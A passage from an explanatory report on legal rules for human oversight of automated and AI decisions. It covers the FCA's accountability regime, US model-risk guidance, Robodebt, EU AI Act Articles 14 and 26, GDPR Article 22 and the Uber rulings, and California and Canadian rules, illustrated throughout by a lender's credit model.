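Firms disagreed about how much guidance they wanted. Some members of the industry body TheCityUK saw value in non-binding examples, while others thought the FCA should clarify only where there was evidence of a problem. Linklaters describe a worry that firms would have to treat any new guidelines as rules.

Mills then led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, published on 6 July 2026. The Mills Review found the existing British framework a credible foundation and set out five levels of AI autonomy, listed in Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. At the lowest level, AI is an assistant that acts on request, and at the highest it carries out approved actions while a human monitors. The lender is now one level below the top, because the model prepares a refusal and an officer signs it off. Automatic refusals would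 move it to the top level. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies as AI becomes more autonomous, but the meaning of "reasonable steps" remained open, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

The FCA published the guidance on 19 October 2026, within the committee's deadline. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026)). Senior managers must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their own area, but they do not have to be technical experts. The FCA considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage. It found that some firms had introduced AI tools before they had clear governance, which left staff with no obvious way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision (National Law Review's *AI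 in UK Financial Services*).

This helps with the dispute over understanding, because it sets the standard at informed challenge rather than technical mastery. It is less helpful on how much checking is enough. The lender's executive still wouldn't know whether to order a reread of refused files when refusals reach 20 percent or 22, or how many files to sample. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). The FCA has a reason to avoid setting a fixed number, since it would suit some lenders badly, but managers may have to wait for the first enforcement case to learn how much checking is enough.

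### A lighter version of the regime

The government and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime. The government's April 2026 plans would let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval first. Managers appointed this way would still be subject to the same requirements. The plans would also remove from statute the Certification Regime, under which firms check each year that certain staff below senior management are fit for their jobs. At some lenders, these staff could include the head of consumer lending.

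The change most relevant to AI is the government's plan to repeal the detailed legal provisions on Statements of Responsibilities and let the regulators decide what to require. Less paperwork need not mean less accountability, but investigators use these statements to find out who was in charge when a model fails. The FCA made a first set of smaller changes to its rules on 24 April 2026. The larger changes need an act of Parliament, and in July the bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

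### Model risk in American banks

American bank supervisors focused on how banks check their models. In guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, they asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them, and compare their predictions with what later happened. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who are independent of the model's developers and have the skill, incentive and influence to get the model changed. According to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026), insurers and financial technology companies copied the approach because the guidance was the most concrete document available.

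Under this approach, someone outside consumer lending would have tested the lender's model regularly and could have found the drift in March. The guidance attached no personal penalty to a named manager if nobody did this testing. The two approaches complement each other, since in Britain a critical validation report and a record of how the manager responded would be good evidence of reasonable steps.

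On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 with a shorter set of principles, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026)). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026)).

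The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although it still covers other AI models (Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*). It therefore applies to an ordinary credit-scoring model at a large bank, but not to an agent that gathers an applicant's documents and drafts the refusal. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they act on that information, banks have less guidance for these systems than for other AI models, even though these systems can do more without a person.

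### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, accountability failed well above the people who handled individual cases. The scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients by spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and comparing the result with the income the person had reported when claiming.

This works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the calculation assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and she appears to have hidden income and to owe money. Staff had previously done more of the checking of such mismatches. The scheme automated much of this work and left recipients to prove the debt wrong,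 sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The scheme used no sophisticated AI, and its calculation worked as designed. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct in every case. The mistake was treating an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and only people with authority over the scheme could correct that.

Some of them had received warnings. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts this way would not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 still said the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. By November 2019 the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000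 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. The Federal Court ruled against it that year.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations, including better oversight of automated decisions and a law change to allow investigations of former agency heads (Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that Scott Morrison, a former minister for social services who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

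Personal consequences for robodebt came slowly. By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found that seven current and former public servants had breached their obligations (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*), and the final count in September was twelve. Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote those still employed, but not those who had left.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. After more than 1,200 complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had engaged in officer misconduct by staying involved despite a declared conflict of interest (Sorensen, in *Mistake or misconduct?*). A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter and reversed the decision. The commission then heard 39 witnesses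 in private and published a 445-page report in March 2026. Independent Australia's critical comment piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* said the report had "all but exonerated" Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme in its early years.

### Accountable officials in Australia

Since September 2024, the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, issued by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, has required most federal agencies to designate an accountable official. That person answers for carrying out the policy across the agency, but not automatically for each AI system. A second version, in effect since 15 December 2025, adds a named owner for each use of AI within its scope.

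With a named owner, staff know whom to warn and investigators know whom to question. Unlike the British regime, the policy creates no special power to fine or ban an official who ignores a warning, so any penalty must come from the ordinary rules of public service.

It might not have covered Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 is automation but hardly AI. The Royal Commission's proposal for a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions would have filled that gap. As of June 2024 the government had not set one up, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. Robodebt already had a publicly known minister and department head, but nobody with the authority to stop the scheme acted on the legal advice.

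## What power to reject an AI recommendation does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for effective oversight, and is meant to give the people who work with these systems some power of their own. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that overseers must have, and each would change something at the electrician's lender.

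### The five abilities at the lender

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. An officer reviewing the electrician's file needs to know that the model has a higher error rate for self-employed applicants, so this information should appear beside the score rather than deep in a manual. Monitoring also requires looking at many files at once, for example in a weekly chart of refusals by type of applicant. Article 14 refers to the overseers in the plural and doesn't explicitly require each of them to have all five abilities, so the lender could probably assign the chart to its credit-risk analyst.

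They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article specifically mentions systems that produce recommendations for people to decide on, as the credit model does. But this is a weak requirement. A reminder at login and an hour of training each year might satisfy it, and an officer who understands automation bias can still accept every refusal. The software company and the lender could do better than Article 14 requires. The company could hide the score until the officer has entered a provisional view. The lender could add test files with recommendations it knows to be wrong, and tell officers afterwards how many they accepted.

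The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. If the model estimates the electrician's chance of default at 9 percent, its prediction is that 91 out of 100 such applicants will repay. A red "REFUSE" banner would hide this, as well as the difference between an estimate of 9 percent and one of 40 percent. The screen should show the estimate, the 8 percent cut-off and the entries that raised the estimate most, such as the eight-week gap in income. Officers also need to know the list's limits. It can show that the gap raised the estimate, but only the papers show that the electrician was in hospital.

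The article requires providers to take account of the interpretation tools "available", so it probably doesn't oblige them to invent new ones. This could leave a gap when nobody can explain a model well. Andrews reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes, warned that training reviewers will be of limited help if they cannot understand how the technology reaches its results.

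The fourth ability is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer might assess the electrician from the papers without opening the score, read the score and set it aside, or reverse a refusal that has already gone out. The software therefore needs to let officers decide manually and reopen closed files. A version that let them override estimates between 8 and 12 percent, but nothing higher, would be hard to reconcile with "any particular situation". However, paragraph 4 doesn't prohibit the lender from requiring officers to write a paragraph for each override while letting them agree with one click.

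Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", through a stop button or a similar procedure. An industrial robot is usually safe when it stands still, but for a credit model someone has to define what safe means. If a data feed fails, switching off the model won't help applicants whose refusals are already queued. A safe stop would hold those refusals and send new applications to officers for manual assessment. Article 14 doesn't specify who may trigger the stop, so the lender would also have to name those people, including someone on duty when the usual person is away.

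### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The system must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that comes before the list and so qualifies all five. Paragraph 3 of the article indicates how to judge what is proportionate, since it ties oversight measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

At the lender, a fairly simple stop procedure may be enough while no refusal takes effect without an officer's approval. It would not be enough for automatic refusals, which could reach hundreds of applicants before anyone noticed a fault. The same reasoning could justify a shorter explanation for a €500 credit limit than for a mortgage.

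The text counts against reading the phrase as permission to leave out an ability because it is expensive to build. Paragraph 1 requires, without qualification, that people can oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 3 mentions risk, autonomy and context but not cost. A provider could reasonably supply a modest version of an ability, but would have trouble defending a system that nobody can override. However, the article sets no fixed scale, so the provider first judges how much is enough, and a regulator or court may disagree after the lender has used the system for years.

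### The provider designs, the deployer staffs

Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the product, such as the override control, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second officer reread twenty refusals of self-employed applicants each week. The provider may also use both.

The deployer has its own duties under Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The deployer must take measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 26(2), it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

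These requirements resemble the conditions for a real override, but here the lender has a legal duty to meet them. If its credit committee routinely reinstated refusals that officers had overridden, the software company would have met its duty by supplying a working control, but the lender would have breached its own by leaving officers without authority. The Act doesn't define support. The recital that introduces these duties, which is an interpretive aid and not binding in itself, mentions AI literacy, training and authority but doesn't clarify what support means. The natural meaning of the word includes enough time and someone to ask.

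Article 26(3) makes it harder to derive a number from that natural meaning. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which affects both staffing and speed. A lender with 400 files a day needs ten officers working eight hours each if each file takes twelve minutes, seventeen if it takes twenty minutes, and two if it takes two minutes. The Act sets no minimum, so the head of consumer lending can choose among these, subject to other law.

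The deployer is free to choose how to carry out the oversight measures, but it must still carry them out and provide the necessary support. Two officers with 200 files each could hardly check anyone's accounts. But the lender and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a review time between two and twenty minutes per file is enough, and the text would not settle the disagreement.

The provider could narrow the range through its instructions. If they specified at least fifteen minutes to review a self-employed applicant, the lender would have to comply or explain why it had not. The provider has a commercial reason not to set a minimum, since a rival product without one would look cheaper to run.

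Article 26 also places a duty to stop on the organisation itself. If the lender has reason to think that the model may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of EU financial services law, but Article 26(2) still requires them to assign oversight to competent people with real authority.

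### Must a person examine every output?

Suppose the lender stops asking officers to approve refusals. The model sends out 75 refusals every evening, and one officer has half an hour beforehand to review the list and hold any back. That allows 24 seconds per applicant. Whether Article 14 permits this depends on whether it requires someone to examine each output or only to be able to intervene.

Most of the wording supports the second reading. People must be *able* to oversee the system, and the provider must *enable* them to override it. The article covers systems with different levels of autonomy and provides for a stop button, which would be less useful if every output had to wait for approval. It expressly requires people to check individual outputs for only one type of biometric system. The drafters could have written a similar rule for credit scores if they had wanted a person to verify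 each one.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes this view, arguing that the article requires that a human be able to override, not that one be present. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has an interest in how firms prove that ability, but his argument relies on the article's text rather than his authority. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, similarly told Andrews that oversight at its most basic means being able to intervene or overrule an algorithm. He did not think this was enough to make a system safe, and complained that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

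The argument for examining every output begins with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Overseers must be able to interpret the output and to reject it in any particular situation, and it is hard to see how an officer could do either without opening the file. The electrician's file contains an error that only someone who reads the papers can find. The officer's right to intervene may be worth very little to a person in the electrician's position if it depends on the officer noticing that file among 74 others.

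Data protection law gives some support to this stricter reading. Kutterer suggested that firms take cues from the GDPR, which expects a "meaningful" level of human involvement. But she was giving practical advice on running an oversight programme, and the GDPR rule protects a right of the person the decision concerns. Applying its whole standard to a duty about product design would be a stretch.

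On balance, the text is better read as requiring the ability to intervene, but that ability has to work in practice. The evening list probably fails this test, because an officer with 24 seconds, a name and a score has no basis for rejecting anything. The lender could improve it by having the software pick out the ten refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those with unusual gaps in income, and giving the officer half an hour for each. This looks much closer to effective oversight, although nobody would read the other 65 files. If the provider's instructions require a person to review each refusal, Article 26(1) obliges the lender to arrange it, whichever reading of Article 14 is right.

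### Two people for a face match

The EU AI Act's express rule on checking individual outputs, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

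Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to find banned supporters, and the system matches a visitor to someone on the list. Two trained stewards must each compare the images before anyone turns the visitor away. The word "separately" matters because a second steward who simply countersigns the first one's conclusion adds very little. If each steward wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, and they err independently, both will confirm only 4 percent. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because a blurred image or a close resemblance is likely to mislead both.

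The two-person rule has exceptions for some of the uses with the most serious consequences. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force in a country with such a law may therefore need only one person to act on a match, even though a stadium may need two to refuse someone entry. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still prohibits them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. In a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they must usually also request authorisation from a judge or a suitable administrative authority within 48 hours.

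### Postponed duties and draft guidance

The AI Act does not yet require the lender to do any of this. Its oversight duties for credit scoring and other Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. For AI that serves as a safety component in medical devices or machinery, which falls under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* page. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, so the dispute over how much a person must examine remains unresolved.

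Official guidance has so far dealt mainly with which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* in May 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that, under the draft, having an HR manager sign off on the final hire does not take a tool that ranks job applicants out of the high-risk category. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, this is because adding a person changes neither the tool's purpose nor the area in which the employer uses it. Article 6(3) of the Act contains a narrow exemption, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

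Bauer treats the draft as support for his reading of Article 14, because its test is whether the person could in fact overturn the output. That is a fair point about classification, but the same test isn't necessarily sufficient for oversight. Under the draft, involving officers does not take the lender's credit model outside the high-risk rules, but the draft doesn't specify how many files those officers have to read.

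The guidelines will not be binding, even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though Addleshaw Goddard expect national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 June 2026, with no date for a final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Two other sets of guidelines, one on the high-risk requirements and one on the obligations of providers and deployers, would be more useful for the lender. The Commission planned to develop both during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

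### California's compromise on clinical judgement

California's legislature considered a similar choice between examining AI outputs and being able to reject them. AB 1979, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, concerns clinical decision support systems. These are AI systems whose predictions or recommendations help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

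According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April 2026 version of the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

Hospitals objected that they would be legally responsible for something only the individual clinician controls, which the California Hospital Association called an "accountability mismatch". The association added that the software hospitals use to share patient records almost always relies on decision support to sort and prioritise information, so hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on tools they could hardly avoid. The first objection has some merit, because a hospital cannot see what a doctor is thinking.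 But a hospital decides how many patients the doctor sees in an hour and how many clicks it takes to decline a recommendation, and both affect how independent the doctor's judgement can be.

By July the legislature had softened the duty. According to the Medical Board of California, the amended bill required hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) keeps both phrases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, nineteen months before Article 14 applies to AI in medical devices in Europe.

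The law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the law as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, but that describes the April bill. Under the final text, a hospital isn't necessarily in breach if a doctor accepts every recommendation for a month, so long as the doctor could have refused. The law doesn't define reasonable steps, but they might include letting a nurse dismiss a sepsis alert without a supervisor's approval and giving the nurse time to examine the patient first.

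California is stricter than the EU in one respect. It bars hospitals and clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital therefore probably could not send out AI diagnoses every evening while a doctor glanced through the list. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no general ban on automatic outputs.

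The law is enforced mainly against professionals. Medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section sets no specific fine for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, although remedies under other laws remain available. Newsom vetoed a companion bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for following or rejecting AI recommendations.

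### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government bases its rules on the effect of the decision. Its directive on automated decision-making, in place since 2019, applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about a department's clients. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so adding a person does not avoid the rules, as in the Commission's draft.

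A department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* matched requirements to each level:

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | The system alone | None | None |
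| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system alone | Documentation | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At the two higher levels, the department also had to build in specific points at which people would intervene before the final decision.

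The scoring matters because a person has to be involved only at Level III and above. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk, 15 percent comes off its risk score.

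Suppose a department uses a credit model like the lender's for small-business loans, and the model scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent. That puts it at Level III, so a person must make each decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the model's score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent. It then drops to Level II and can refuse applicants by itself.

Rewarding departments for making a system safer makes some sense, but some of the 62 points could come from consultations and privacy measures, which would do nothing for an applicant whose hospital stay the model mistook for financial distress. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. A department that knows little about a risk could therefore receive a lower level than one that has studied it.

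The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed a more demanding role for reviewers. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". At every level, they would be able to override the system, and departments would have to document overrides and use them to find and correct faults. Article 14 leaves open whether people must examine recommendations or only be able to intervene. The draft would require examination where the stakes are high and only the ability to intervene at lower levels.

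The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* page lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the main improvements. The extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level.

The 2023 directive also made one official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for all these requirements. That official had to ensure that the system allowed human intervention and that staff were trained to review and explain its results. Under Article 14, the corresponding duty falls on the provider as a company.

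## When does a decision count as made by a human?

Canada's directive applies whether or not an officer makes the final decision. Many other rules apply only when no person took a meaningful part, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by having someone sign off. If the electrician's lender sent out refusals automatically each evening, these rules would apply, but they might not if a loan officer clicked to approve each refusal. Courts and legislators have had to work out how much the officer must do before the decision counts as made by a human.

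### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

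There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which could matter if the model used the electrician's hospital stay.

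These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. The lender therefore can't hand them to the software company by contract. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a blog post for a training firm, that a supplier's compliance documents are evidence about the tool and don't show whether anyone at the lender looked at the output.

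### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

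The judges were worried about a gap in protection. The bank makes the decision but may not know how the agency calculated the score, while the agency knows but claims it decided nothing. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, a clerk's signature could leave the applicant with nobody obliged to explain the score. After the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions for its own scoring, whatever the clerk does.

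The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off. The bank's officers may be relying strongly on the score, or they might have reached most of the same results from the application papers alone. To tell which, someone would have to know what the officers did before they agreed with the score.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies inside a single organisation. The electrician's lender both runs the credit model and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise. A court could still apply the same test and ask whether the loan officer adds anything to the score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already asked a similar question about Uber.

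### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by several Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because specialists in a risk team in Kraków examined the flagged accounts and two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

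The appeal court found that Uber's decisions to cut off drivers were solely automated, because the human contribution was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what they had assessed, and nobody had spoken to the drivers beforehand. A second reviewer doesn't help much if neither reviewer has any information beyond what the software reported.

The Ola case was simpler, because the company's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, and no employee checked the deductions first. The court treated these as automated decisions too.

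The Uber ruling depended partly on what the company failed to prove, so it doesn't establish that two trained reviewers in a distant office can never make a real decision. The result might have been different if Uber had produced notes in which reviewers rejected some fraud flags and explained why.

A much larger penalty followed on 17 August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts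 over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive, but it is little help to a company trying to judge whether its reviewers do enough.

### What regulators look for

In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply whatever the system produces, the decision still counts as solely automated.

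The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly advised in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other factors, and be able to go against it. California's privacy regulations define human involvement in much the same way. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, they require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

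At the lender, an officer who reads the accounts and can approve the van loan would probably pass all of these tests, but one who sees only "9 percent, refuse" would fail them, even with twelve minutes to look at it.

Hennis adds his own test, that reviewers should depart from the system's recommendations often enough "to prove the route is real". Rare disagreement is a useful warning sign, but the test would be a poor legal rule. A reviewer of an excellent system might have good reason to agree 500 times in a row, and a quota for disagreement would lead reviewers to override recommendations just to meet it. None of the three regulators sets a minimum time per case either. This lets reviewers decide simple cases quickly, but they can't be sure in advance that five minutes is enough.

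### Britain has changed the rule, and the EU may

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

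The larger change is that organisations may now take most solely automated decisions on ordinary legal grounds, such as a legitimate business interest, instead of having to fit one of three exceptions. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely still apply to sensitive data.

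If the electrician's lender used automatic refusals in Britain, it would therefore have less reason to pay an officer to approve them as a formality. It could admit that the refusals were automated and provide the safeguards. That would be more honest than having an officer click through the list, but most of the protection would come after the refusal and depend on the applicant using it. The ICO's guidance on AI predates the Act, and the regulator has been preparing new guidance on automated decisions that reflects the change.

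The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. It would rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

Today the lender can hardly claim that automatic refusals are necessary, because its officers can read a file in twelve minutes. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer defeat the claim. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal, and until they do, the current Article 22 applies.

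### California's two tiers

California has taken a different approach to discipline and dismissal. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to these decisions from 1 July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human judgement, so an employer can't avoid the law merely by having a manager make the final decision. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

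The law bars an employer from relying *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on its output must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, name a contact for questions, and explain that retaliation is illegal. On request, the employee can get a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

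The law doesn't define "primarily". Suppose the lender opens an office in California and uses software to score its loan officers. The software flags ten of them for dismissal, and a manager reads their personnel files and dismisses six. If relying primarily on the score means giving it more than half the weight, the manager may be unable to tell whether it counted that much. If it means that the manager would not have considered dismissing an officer without the flag, the lender relied primarily on the software in all six cases.

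Employers have a reason to prefer the narrower meaning, because an employer that relied on a system only secondarily doesn't have to provide corroboration or notice. The law counters this by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The drafting is untidy because the clause that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out termination. An employer might try to argue that the burden doesn't shift in dismissal cases, although the same sentence later mentions termination.

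In practice, the employee also has to suspect that the system was involved. If an employer privately concludes that a score played only a secondary role in its decision to dismiss a loan officer, the officer gets no notice and may never learn that the score existed.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek court orders and punitive damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. One article in the National Law Review criticises the law for not letting employees sue for lost wages or emotional distress. Another predicts attempts to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for labour-law penalties on behalf of the state. A unionised workplace can opt out through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the law and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

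### Checking a score against its own data

The strongest criticism of SB 947, made in SmarterArticles' blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), is that a reviewer could end up checking the machine's output against the same data that produced it. The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision using that data or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews.

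Suppose the lender's software recommends dismissing any loan officer who averages fewer than 35 files a day over three months. One officer averages 31. The reviewer opens the activity log, confirms that the average is 31, and signs. That check would catch an arithmetic error or a mix-up between two employees. It wouldn't reveal that the officer closed fewer files because she telephoned applicants like the electrician and found mistakes in the model's recommendations. Robodebt had the same weakness, because it drew a wrong inference from correct sums.

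One answer to this objection is that the law's text allows the reviewer to find the output "incomplete or misleading", and an average that ignores phone calls could be both. But a reviewer who looks only at the log can't know about the calls, and the law doesn't clearly require anyone to look further.

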